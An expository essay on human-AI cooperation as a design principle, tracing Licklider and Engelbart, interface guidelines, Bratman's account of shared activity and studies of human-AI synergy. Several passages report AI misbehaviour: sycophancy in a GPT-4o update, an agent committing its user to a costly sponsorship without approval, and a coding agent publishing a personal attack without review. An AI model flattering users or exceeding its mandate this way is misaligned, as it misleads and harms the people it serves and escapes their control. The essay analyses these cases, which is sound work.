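# Human-AI cooperation as a design principle: keeping people in charge, sharing the thinking, being readable and learning from the person

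## What the principle asks of an AI collaborator

Human-AI cooperation is a proposed design principle for AI systems that work with people. Its supporters want an AI system to act as a collaborator that does a large share of the work, while the person it works for still understands that work and decides what matters in it. The principle comes mainly from human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, and it has four requirements.

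- Control: the person has a real say at every decision point, meaning a moment in shared work where the choice depends on what the person wants or would have to answer for.
- Shared thinking: the person and the system work through the problem together, so that the person does some of the reasoning and does not just receive a conclusion.
- Readability: the person can see what the system is aiming at and how uncertain its results are.
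- Learning: over time the system comes to know the person's goals, values and circumstances, and its help improves accordingly.

A system can still do things by itself. Suppose the owner of a bakery is deciding whether to open a second shop, and an AI agent is helping her. It reads her accounts, builds forecasts for the new shop, drafts replies to the landlord of an empty unit across town and remembers what she told it in earlier conversations. She has no reason to approve every formula in the spreadsheet, but the length of the lease and the size of the loan are decision points. Another is whether she wants to spend her mornings driving between two shops, which appears nowhere in the accounts.

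### What present systems do

An assistant is an AI system that answers a person in conversation. An agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as files, browsers or code. Both run on a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. The bakery owner might ask an assistant what a break clause in a lease is. For a longer task, she could give an agent the lease and three years of sales records and let it work for an afternoon.

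Because an agent acts, its makers have to decide when it should stop and check with the person. One common method is for the agent to look into the task, present a plan and change nothing until the person approves it. xAI's *Plan Mode* documentation recommends this for unclear requirements and high-impact changes, and advises users to skip it for obvious fixes. A permission prompt is narrower, as the agent stops just before a single action and asks for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has both. In Manual mode, it stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, the user can approve the plan, rewrite it in a text editor or send it back with changes.

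Permission prompts are becoming less common, however. By November 2026, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal started by default in Anthropic's auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the person's place. It blocks actions that go beyond the request or that seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. Auto mode also steers the agent toward continuing without asking clarifying questions. Anthropic warns that auto mode does not guarantee safety and should not replace review of sensitive operations. For routine edits this is probably a good trade-off, since a person who is prompted every minute may well stop reading the prompts. But this kind of reviewer checks whether an action is dangerous or outside the request, and it cannot look up what the person wants, such as whether the bakery owner wants a ten-year lease.

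Many assistants also keep a stored memory, information about a person that carries over between conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, a user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, but the summary may leave details out, and deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it. So even a careful user has an incomplete view of the user model, which is whatever the system has stored or inferred about her.

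Developers also train models on human approval. People rate or compare answers, and training shifts the model toward the kind they liked. This makes assistants more useful, but it carries a known risk because people do not always approve of what helps them. An owner who badly wants a second shop may well give a thumbs-up to the forecast that favours it. In May 2025, OpenAI explained that an update to its GPT-4o model had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. The company's early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may together have made the model sycophantic, so that it agreed with or flattered people at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

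### Licklider and Engelbart

The idea of the computer as a partner in thinking is older than any of these products. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) takes its title from the biological term for a close union of two unlike organisms, such as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. Licklider, a psychologist, expected people to set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results, and computers to do the routine work of preparing for a decision.

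Licklider's evidence was a diary of his own working hours from the spring and summer of 1957. He found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think, on tasks such as searching, calculating and plotting graphs. Once, when comparing six experiments on how well listeners understand speech in noise, he spent several hours converting the data into comparable form and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. He also remarked in passing, perhaps more tellingly, that he had been choosing problems based more on the clerical effort involved than on their intellectual difficulty.

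The bakery owner is in much the same position, with weeks of sorting receipts ahead of a decision that may take her an evening. (Licklider would have been surprised to find her there. He thought a corporation president would take up symbiosis "only as an avocation", because business usually moves slowly enough for briefings and conferences.)

He thought two other arrangements fell short of symbiosis. In the older one, the machine merely extends the human arm or eye, and the person supplies all the initiative. In the other, which he called "semi-automatic", engineers set out to automate everything but had to leave human operators the functions that proved infeasible to automate. He wrote that the people in such a system are "there more to help than to be helped". Someone who spends the day clicking through an agent's permission prompts is in a similar position.

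Licklider also saw that people in 1960 had to instruct computers step by step, whereas they could give a colleague a goal and leave the steps open. He wanted computers that could work from goals, and agents now do. This creates a difficulty he did not dwell on, because giving an agent a goal does not mean approving the steps it takes to get there.

Licklider did not think the partnership would last for ever. He was willing to concede that machines would one day do most of the thinking, and he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would start solving serious military problems in about 1980. That left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He divided the labour by what people and machines each did well at the time, and much of that has changed. Present models propose hypotheses and evaluate options, which he reserved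 largely for people. The case for leaving certain choices to the person therefore has to rest on whose choices they are, not on the machine's weakness. The bakery owner's savings are at stake and her name goes on the lease, however good the forecast becomes.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, the engineer Engelbart (1962) looked beyond the division of labour to the person's whole way of working. He defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, gain the comprehension they need, and find solutions. Because the definition lists comprehension separately from solutions, a system that gives a good answer but leaves the person understanding no more than before does only part of what Engelbart wanted. The demand for shared thinking also starts from the person's need to understand the problem.

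Engelbart illustrated the idea with an architect who works at a screen with a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect enters walls and floors, looks at the building from the road, and moves the structure five feet. The computer calculates that one window will throw glare onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart credited the added intelligence to the combined system of a human being and the language, artifacts and methods that he or she has trained to use, rather than to the computer or the architect alone. He abbreviated this system H-LAM/T.

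One element of that system, which Engelbart called the executive capability, bears directly on agents. He broke the writing of a memo into smaller processes such as planning, composing and distributing, and pointed out that something must also call on these processes in the right order and at the right time. The architect holds nearly all of this capability, because the clerk does what he asks, when he asks. An agent takes over much of it, since it picks the next file to open and the next figure to compute, and judges when the job is finished. Engelbart's picture therefore does not settle how a person should keep control of an agent. The training in H-LAM/T is also only the human's, and the demand that the machine should learn about the person came later.

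### From interface guidelines to principles for agents

The partnership idea has since gone by many names. *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations* (Cila, 2022) lists symbiotic interaction, human-AI teaming and cooperative AI among them, and builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of shared activity. Designers of commercial products needed something more practical. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019), from Microsoft, condenses more than 150 recommendations into 18 guidelines. Eight of them correspond to principles Eric Horvitz published in 1999 for mixed-initiative interfaces, where either the person or the program can take the lead. Forty-nine design practitioners then tested the guidelines on 20 popular products, looking at features such as autocomplete, route planning and music recommendations. They recorded 313 cases where a product followed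 a guideline and 277 where it broke one. One of the guidelines that products broke most often was "Make clear why the system did what it did."

Several of the 18 guidelines anticipate the demands for readability and learning. For example, designers should make clear how well a system can do what it does, and the system should learn from the user's behaviour. Control has a smaller place. An early version of the list included a guideline on informing the user when to take control, but Amershi and colleagues found few instances of it in the products they inspected and folded it into a broader one about scaling back a service when in doubt. That was sensible for autocomplete, where a bad suggestion is easy to ignore, but a bad letter to a landlord is harder to ignore. None of the 18 concerns whether the person still does any of the reasoning, which was the whole point for Licklider and Engelbart.

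Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* that the 1999 and 2019 lists served bounded tasks like search and recommendation. Agents add control shared between person and system over long stretches of work, memory across sessions, use in emotionally sensitive settings and recovery from complicated failures. From 106 research papers, they derived 14 principles, grouped by when they apply: at the start, during interaction, over time, and when things go wrong. Control now has its own principle, under which person and agent negotiate who leads and the person can override the agent at any point. Agents should also make their intentions visible, in as much detail as the task and the user's expertise call for, and remember the user's values and goals as well as past actions. No principle exactly matches shared thinking, but the closest is one against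 unhealthy dependency, which requires designs to preserve the person's autonomy and competence.

The team then rated nine products on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). ChatGPT had the highest average, +1.14, and Character.ai, a platform for talking with invented characters, had the lowest, −0.36. Products did best on the principles for behaviour during an interaction and worst on those for behaviour over time. Preventing dependency averaged −1.22, the lowest average Zhu and colleagues report for any principle, and keeping goals and values in memory averaged −0.50.

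These are early results from three evaluators, all from the team that wrote the principles, who spent about an hour and a half on each product. That is a short time for judging how a product affects someone over months, so the low scores are better evidence of missing features than of the effects of long use. Much of the underlying research also tested older, scripted agents. Zhu and colleagues reply that the principles reflect the relationship between person and agent and do not depend on the technology. That is plausible for control but less obviously so for the finer points, since their principle on repairing misunderstandings rests mainly on a single study of conversational agents. The products also change quickly. The team describes Claude Code as working with step-by-step approval from the user, but a few months later its interactive sessions no longer started that way by default.

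### How each demand could fail in the bakery

Suppose the owner approves a plan whose fourth step is "reply to the landlord", and the agent's reply accepts a ten-year lease. The agent asked for permission and got it, but the owner didn't control the decision because she didn't know the step included it.

Shared thinking can fail even when the answer is right. Suppose an agent gives a shop owner a forecast for a second shop, with a recommendation at the top to open it. She reads that line and makes an appointment at the bank. The loan officer asks what happens if a third of the new shop's customers are people who used to go to the first one. The forecast may well allow for this, but she can't answer because she has never thought about it, and she will have to run both shops if it happens.

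An AI might forecast a shop owner's second-year profit by assuming that her new shop will sell as much per square metre as her old one, which is next to a railway station. If its summary gives a single number, without that assumption or a range, it fails at readability because she cannot tell whether the number is a solid estimate or a guess.

Problems with learning from the person develop more slowly. In January she told the agent that she wanted to grow the business, and it saved this. By September her father is ill and she would like a quiet year, but she has not told the agent, so its drafts still favor expansion. An agent without memory would not make this mistake, but she would have to explain each time that she refuses to borrow against her house. The outdated note may also bias the forecast toward opening, and if the forecast does not show its assumptions, she is unlikely to notice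 before the reply to the landlord goes out.

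## How cooperation differs from delegation and from using a tool

The owner whose agent accepted a ten-year lease had delegated a task, and the agent had completed it, though she may have believed that the two of them were working together. People call almost any work with AI "collaboration", so this section separates four arrangements by who sets the goal, who adjusts to whom, and who can change the plan once work is under way.

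| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who adjusts to whom | Who can change the plan midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | The person | The person adjusts to the tool | Only the person |
| Delegation | The person | The agent fits its work to her instructions | The agent, until it reports back |
| Supervision | The person | The person keeps up with the agent and watches for trouble | The agent, though the person can stop or override it |
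| Cooperation | The person, though the agent can question it | Each adjusts to the other | Either can propose a change, and the person settles the decision points |

When the owner types a loan amount and an interest rate into a repayment calculator, she is using a tool. She enters the figures in the form it accepts and decides for herself what to do about the result. An assistant can be a tool in this sense too, as when she pastes in a letter and asks it to find the spelling mistakes.

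A person delegates when she names an outcome and leaves the steps to the agent, as in "get me three quotes for fitting out the empty unit". Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, a paper on who should be liable when agents cause harm, describes this as the human controlling the "what" and the agent the "how". This is convenient because nobody works out every step in advance. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, observes that ordinary plans are also partial. Someone who plans to visit a sister in Boston can leave the trip from the airport for later, trusting that they will work it out in time. When a person delegates, the agent fills these gaps instead.

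Yao discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a 24,000 Swiss franc sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he ended up paying nearly 4,000 euros to attend. It is hard to call the agent's action disobedience, since the sponsorship was a means to what he had asked for, but he had never seen that part of the plan.

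In supervision, the agent runs the plan and the person watches, ready to step in. Suppose an agent answers a landlord's emails all afternoon and shows her each reply for thirty seconds before sending it. She can block a bad reply, but she has to work at the agent's pace, and the agent doesn't learn from the block what she would rather have written.

Now suppose that, halfway through its forecast, the agent sees from the floor plan that the unit has no room for an oven, and tells the owner before continuing. She says she could bake everything in the first shop and drive it over, and she calls her head baker to ask about an earlier start. The agent reworks the forecast to include a van and a four o'clock shift. When she sees the new figures, she drops her idea of selling sandwiches there. This is cooperation because each changed plans in response to the other. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues,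 in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, put this interdependence at the centre of designing machines to work as teammates.

A single afternoon's work can include all four arrangements, so the labels fit individual steps better than whole projects. Yao classifies steps for this reason. In one of Yao's examples, an operator told a coding agent to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about the work. After a software maintainer rejected its code, the agent reportedly wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer without the operator's review. The job began as delegation, but Yao treats the attack as a shift toward "autonomous drift", in which an agent takes up an aim that nobody gave it.

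### Bratman's conditions

Bratman's 1992 paper *Shared Cooperative Activity* sets a stricter test for working together. Hoffman's *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (2003) identifies three defining features of such activity: mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Each participant must also intend the joint activity, their separate plans must mesh, and all of this must be common knowledge between them.

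Responsiveness is the condition that agents come closest to meeting. They revise a draft when the user objects and try another route when a search finds nothing. But Bratman uses an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to show that responsiveness is not enough. Strangers on a crowded pavement adjust to each other to avoid colliding, but they are not walking together, because their adjustments aren't guided by something they are doing jointly. Similarly, an agent that makes its forecast more optimistic each time the owner objects is highly responsive to her without helping her decide.

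In Bratman's later version of commitment, each participant's intention persists if, and only if, the other's does, other things being equal. Agents are reasonably good at persisting while the person does, since they can pursue a task over many steps and pick up a saved plan the next day, but they can fail to stop when the person's intention lapses. An agent scheduled to follow up with the landlord every Monday will carry on after its owner has lost interest, unless she remembers to cancel it.

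Mutual support between a person and an agent is lopsided. Hoffman takes it to mean actions whose sole purpose is to support what the other is trying to do, and notes that Bratman requires it only in some circumstances. An agent can give this support by preparing the owner for her meeting at the bank, which is her part of the work. But when she finds a missing invoice for the agent, she is still helping with her own forecast. It is not clear that the agent has any project of its own for her to support.

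Bratman (2008) also limits his central cases to groups in which nobody has authority over the others, so they include a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. The design principle deliberately departs from that model by letting the person make the final decision. Bratman's conditions can therefore help to identify cooperative arrangements, but not to decide who should lead them.

### What joint activity needs in practice

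In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) treated the question as a design problem. They wrote that people in a joint activity must be able to predict and direct one another, maintain common ground, and enter into a Basic Compact, an often tacit agreement to work together. The compact can mean putting the team's goals ahead of one's own short-term goals, and it requires anyone who drops out to let the others know.

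Agents may become harder to predict as they improve. Klein and colleagues pointed to airline pilots, who sometimes wondered what their flight management system was doing, why, and what it would do next. They also warned that an agent that adapts to a person may become less predictable to that person, so learning from the person can conflict with being readable. Showing a plan in advance helps, at least until the agent has to depart from it.

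Directability means that each party can assess and modify what the others are doing as conditions change. Users can direct current agents fairly well by interrupting them, editing their plans or limiting what they may do. But agents can do little to direct users beyond asking questions and making requests, which users may ignore.

Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share. At an Army exercise, Klein and colleagues saw a brigade commander call a member of his staff to make sure he had noticed a change on a large shared display. Both had access to the display, but the commander could not tell whether the other man had taken in the change. Similarly, an agent that lists its assumptions on page six of a forecast cannot tell whether the owner has taken them in. Asking the owner one short question would do more to remove that doubt than writing the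 list more clearly.

In 2004, the team thought that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the Basic Compact. They imagined that agents might one day be team members the way a young child or a novice can be, with a brittle and literal-minded grasp of language. Present models handle language far better than that, but it is still doubtful that they commit to the compact. An agent may report that it is stuck because its developers trained it to, without having agreed to anything.

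Researchers still use the framework. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) draws on it to develop questionnaires about how cooperative an AI partner seems to the person working with it. The person's impression is useful to know, but an agent might score well by flattering them.

### Can a system with nothing at stake cooperate?

All this tests behaviour, and a critic can object that cooperation depends on the mental states behind it. *From Passive Tool to Socio-cognitive Teammate* (2025) explains that human collaborators share goals, beliefs and attention, whereas AI systems, on a widely held view, have no conscious experience or real understanding, so people have no one to share these with. Yao accepts much of this and says users experience a "functional illusion" of shared activity, which leads them to trust the system more and check it less. The agent also has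 nothing to lose, while the owner loses their savings if the second shop fails.

On Bratman's account, the point about stakes is weaker than it looks, because participants can have different reasons for joining in and need not owe each other anything. He imagines a string quartet of readers of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, who deny having any obligations to one another but can still play together. They do need intentions, though, and whether an agent has any depends on how much an intention requires. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, treat the ability to act as a set of capacities that come in degrees, such as pursuing goals, planning and learning from feedback. By that measure, even a "smart" robotic vacuum cleaner has a little of this ability, and current AI agents have a good deal more, although people still set most of their goals.

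Designers can reply that they only need the functional pattern. *The Workflow as Medium* (2025), which describes creative work with a team of AI personas, argues that what the interaction achieves matters more than what the collaborator is. Bratman's account gives this reply some support, because he offers his conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary. He also allows that different psychological mechanisms could serve the same function. He was writing about people, though, so applying his account to software is a stretch. Strasser (2024) places exchanges with language models somewhere between mere tool use and full social interaction. The reply seems right for practical purposes, because the owner is better off if the agent mentions the missing oven in time, whatever is happening inside the agent.

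But an agent can show the whole pattern and still serve someone other than its user. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that a machine may have considerable freedom in how it pursues its goals, but at least one human always chooses those goals, and that human's interests may differ from the user's. Their main concern is the workplace, where an AI "co-worker" will probably belong to the employer. The bakery owner has the same reason for caution if her agent comes free with a business account and keeps recommending a loan, even though it might be responsive, predictable and easy to direct.

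The reply also doesn't settle who is responsible for the result. A business partner who had accepted the ten-year lease without asking her would owe her an explanation, and possibly money. Yao holds the people around the agent responsible instead of the agent, and often the developer, if nothing in the design made the agent stop before a large commitment. "Cooperation" is still a reasonable name for a way of organising work, as long as nobody takes the word as a reason to trust the system like a colleague.

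### When the AI runs the workflow

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that reverses the usual roles. The AI runs the work and calls on a person when it needs one, much as an agent calls on a search engine. Participants first answered eight questions about their abilities, what they knew and how much they wanted to decide themselves. The system then broke the task into steps and assigned each one to the AI or the user. It gave the user steps that required things like a preference, a judgement, private information or authorisation.

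Thirty-two people took part, half planning trips and half outlining stories. Each did two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with a conventional system in which the person led and the AI had the same specialist tools. Both systems ran on GPT-4o, by now an old model. The trip plans averaged 86.7 per cent accuracy with Human Tool and 72.7 per cent with the conventional system. A language model scored the stories, which averaged 68.4 with Human Tool and 58.6 with the conventional system, and human raters also preferred the Human Tool versions. Writers reported less mental effort with Human Tool (70.6 against 87.9), but the difference among trip planners was not statistically significant.

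These are sizeable gains for a small study, but it is hard to say what caused them. The AI in Human Tool was also instructed to guide people step by step, encourage them, show empathy and use the occasional emoji, any of which might have helped. The experiment did not test people without AI or the AI alone, so it compares two ways of pairing them and cannot show whether pairing is worthwhile.

Tang and colleagues maintain that the design still centres people. They call humans "the ultimate locus of value", since users' satisfaction and sense of authorship remain among the standards of success, and they argue that each human contribution has more effect because the system asks for it where it matters. This confuses benefiting from the work with being in charge of it. An operation is done for the patient, who decides very little during it. Some participants said they felt "carried along", and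 the team suggests adding checkpoints to make the user's control more explicit. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports a sharper version of the problem. When the AI produced the ideas and the text and people only approved them, the work was efficient but less interesting and less varied, and participants felt less ownership of it.

By the conditions above, Human Tool is partly cooperative. It responds to people at the points where their answers change the plan, and it keeps an agenda of finished, current and waiting steps, which helps with common ground. It also directs people, which ordinary agents rarely do. Users have less power to direct it. They can express dissatisfaction and give final approval, but an "AI Manager" is instructed to set the task goals and maintain the agenda. The researchers wrote the assignments, so the experiment did not test what happens when a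 user wants a different goal. The arrangement would be cooperation if the bakery owner could rewrite the agenda as well as answer questions from it, but otherwise it is closer to delegation with well-timed questions.

### The argument for cooperation

The case for the design principle rests on four premises:

1. The person knows things that matter to the decision and that the system does not know.
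2. The person and the system together do better than either would alone.
3. People have a claim to author their own decisions.
4. People must stay competent to judge the system's work.

If all four hold, a system should neither take over a person's decisions nor simply carry out orders. But some could be true even if others are false. For example, people might have a claim to make their own decisions even where the system would decide better without them.

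The first premise is easiest to defend for private facts. The owner knows that her head baker is thinking of leaving, and this isn't in any spreadsheet. But she can tell the system this in one sentence, and a system that can read her messages might find it without her help. This part of the gap shrinks as systems gain access to more information and retain more of it.

It is harder to find out what the owner wants. Chai and Railton point out that a person's choices usually fit many different combinations of beliefs and preferences. If she turned down a loan three years ago, she may dislike debt, or she may only have disliked the interest rate. They add that people face the same problem with one another, yet still form models of each other that are good enough for agreements and long relationships. The problem is a reason to expect a system to make mistakes, but it doesn't prove that the system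 can never know what she wants.

Sometimes a person has no settled preference to find. One sample profile from Tang and colleagues describes a traveller who has "limited awareness of personal preferences and often feels uncertain". The bakery owner may likewise not know how she feels about driving between two shops until she sees a week's timetable. The system can't learn a preference she hasn't formed by asking the right question, but it can help her work out what she wants by giving her something to react to. This makes the premise as stated false, but if anything it strengthens the case for thinking together.

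The Human Tool experiment is weaker evidence on this than it might seem. Trip planners rated Human Tool much higher for drawing on their knowledge and preferences (6.1 against 3.3 on the questionnaire). But scripts scored the plans' accuracy by checking them against set constraints, and the preferences in the assignments belonged to imaginary travellers, such as a party of four who liked American and Mediterranean food. The plans could therefore score better without using anything that only the participant knew.

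The first premise probably holds for most decisions like the owner's, which depend heavily on local facts and personal wishes, but less often for technical questions such as how to structure the spreadsheet. Even where it holds, it only justifies having the system ask the person, which Human Tool already does. Any reason for her to stay in charge after she answers has to come from the other three premises. Whether pairs do better, what people lose when something else decides for them, and whether they keep the skill to check its work are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

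## Whether people and AI do better together than apart

The second of the four premises is the easiest to test by experiment. It holds that a person and an AI system do better together than either would alone, which is a stronger claim than that AI helps people. Suppose the bakery owner guesses each evening whether she will sell out the next day. She is right 60 per cent of the time on her own, an AI forecast is right 75 per cent of the time, and she is right 70 per cent of the time when she sees the forecast before guessing. Researchers call her 10-point improvement over guessing alone augmentation. Synergy is the improvement over whichever of the two does better alone. Here it is minus 5 points, because she could have been right 75 per cent of the time by copying the forecast.

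Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, point out that augmentation is easy when the AI is more accurate than the person, because the person can improve just by always following its advice. They ask why a person should then be involved at all, except for ethical or legal reasons. The claim that people and AI do better together than apart therefore requires synergy, meaning that the pair outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone.

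### The average results

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper put different kinds of score on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. On average, the combinations did better than the person alone (augmentation, 0.64) but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (synergy, −0.23).

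The losses came from decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options and synergy averaged −0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, it averaged +0.19. With only 34 results, that gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks include a lot of routine work that people can leave to an AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

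Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered even more. Synergy averaged +0.46 when the person was better and −0.54 when the AI was. The team illustrates this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who kept the screen layout and the AI's accuracy the same across different tasks. The table compares two of those tasks with the bakery example.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
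|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing whether the bakery will sell out (invented) | 60% | 75% | 70% | +10 | −5 |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A simpler reason may be that the person made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems. A skilled person can ignore a weak AI without making the result worse, but an unskilled person who overrules a strong AI will usually make the answer worse. The comparison is also demanding because the researchers knew afterwards whether the person or the AI had been better, and the bakery owner may not know that when she has to choose.

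The same three researchers now run an updated version of this work in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents search for new papers and extract the numbers, and the averages change as evidence arrives. The new analysis covers only generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, and shares almost no studies with the 2024 analysis. By October 2026 it included 420 papers. Augmentation averaged 0.53 across 1,955 results, and synergy averaged −0.35 across 171. Leaving out eight outlying experiments reduces the synergy loss to −0.20.

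The synergy figure is based on much less evidence because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and those may differ from the rest in other ways. The pipeline can also make mistakes, but a second agent, built on a different company's model, rechecked the figures from 30 papers and found no incorrect means, standard deviations or sample sizes.

The researchers also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. AI improved people's scores most where it was better at the task than they were, mainly in decision tasks. Explanations were associated with more augmentation, though they had made no clear difference in 2024. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, gained less than other participants. Augmentation and synergy were both higher when the person and the AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of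 the task.

These comparisons are exploratory. The team tested each feature separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be chance. Dividing the work still looks most promising, because it avoids having a weaker judge overrule a stronger one. But only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance, and their average synergy of +0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. In the bakery, the agent could work out the loan repayments at several interest rates while the owner estimates how many of her regulars live near the new unit, without either second-guessing the other.

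### Why different mistakes help

Synergy is only possible if the person gets some things right that the AI gets wrong. Suppose the bakery's owner predicts Saturday sales of 440 loaves, the AI predicts 380, and the bakery sells 400. The average of their predictions is 410, which is closer than either. If the AI had predicted 420, the average would have been 430, and the AI's number alone would have been closer. Averaging works best when one prediction is too high and the other too low, because the errors partly cancel out.

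A person and an AI are more likely to do better together when their errors are independent. For two equally accurate forecasters with no general tendency to guess high or low, the variance of the error in their average is σ²(1 + ρ)/2, where σ² is the variance of each one's error and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Averaging halves the variance if the errors are independent (ρ = 0) but doesn't reduce it if they are identical (ρ = 1).

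Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, measured this kind of overlap using 4,800 images labelled by both people and image-recognition programs. The correlation between a person's confidence in the possible labels and a program's was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people or two programs. In the formula above, these values would cut the variance by 30 and 15 per cent respectively, although labelling images is not quite the same as averaging numbers. Mixed pairs were generally very accurate. But a person paired with AlexNet, an older and weaker program, did not always do better than two people, so a partner with different errors can still be too inaccurate to help.

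*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, found the same pattern in medicine. The researchers took 2,133 written cases, for which doctors had given 40,762 sets of diagnoses, and had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnose them too. Each doctor or model could rank several diagnoses. A formula then combined the lists, giving more weight to higher-ranked diagnoses and to more accurate sources. Four of the five models outperformed the average doctor, yet adding a single doctor's list improved every model's results.

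The models left the correct diagnosis off their lists in 34 to 54 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In 30 to 38 per cent of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it. When both were wrong, two models were also more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis than a doctor and a model were. Combining answers from a mixed group therefore strengthened the correct diagnosis, because the wrong answers were spread across different diagnoses.

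Zöller and colleagues caution that an expert panel selected the cases, perhaps partly for their teaching value, so the gains in a real clinic would probably be smaller. The doctors also never saw the models' answers. The study shows that doctors and models had different useful information, but it didn't test whether a doctor working with a model could use the model's information.

Newer models may offer less of this benefit. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5. The correlation between their errors was 0.96 on a set of questions about future events and 0.22 on predictions about the results of 43 social science experiments. Asking the model to reason as a contrarian lowered these correlations to 0.50 and −0.34 respectively, but combining the forecasts still improved accuracy only slightly.

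Byun and Wilder also worked out how much shared error a person can tolerate when she does not know how good the AI is. In their basic model, adding the AI's forecast is guaranteed to improve on her own only if

γ < δ × n.

Here γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's, δ is the smallest covariance she expects between the AI's forecast and the truth, and n is the share of the variation in her own forecast that is noise. Covariance measures how far two quantities move together. An expert has a small n, so even a little shared error can remove the guarantee. This condition is only for augmentation, and synergy is harder to achieve.

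### Why people miss the gains

Doctors may gain little from working directly with an AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases, some with a language model and some with only their usual resources. The median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review, also found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

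One possible reason is that people rarely get a chance to learn when the AI is reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition that told people the right answer after each case.

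Average synergy was −0.17 without feedback and +0.12 with it, though either figure could be zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, synergy averaged −0.31 without feedback, a clear loss, and +0.30 with it, though the second figure is based on just 24 results and is also too uncertain to rule out zero. One possible reason is that an explanation can sound convincing whether or not the answer is right, and people need to see some outcomes to tell the difference. But none of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so something else about the studies that gave feedback could be responsible.

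Feedback is also easier to get for some decisions than for others. The bakery owner finds out by closing time whether the bread forecast was right, and after a month she may know that it does badly on market days. A forecast for a second shop might take two years to check. If she decides not to open it, she will never find out how the shop would have done.

How the AI helps may matter as well. Much of the research tests one-off advice that people cannot question, which is a poor model of cooperation. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with an AI. People alone got 55.5 per cent right, GPT-4o alone got 71 per cent, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B alone got 39 per cent. Working with Llama raised people's scores by an estimated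 16 percentage points, and working with GPT-4o by an estimated 24.

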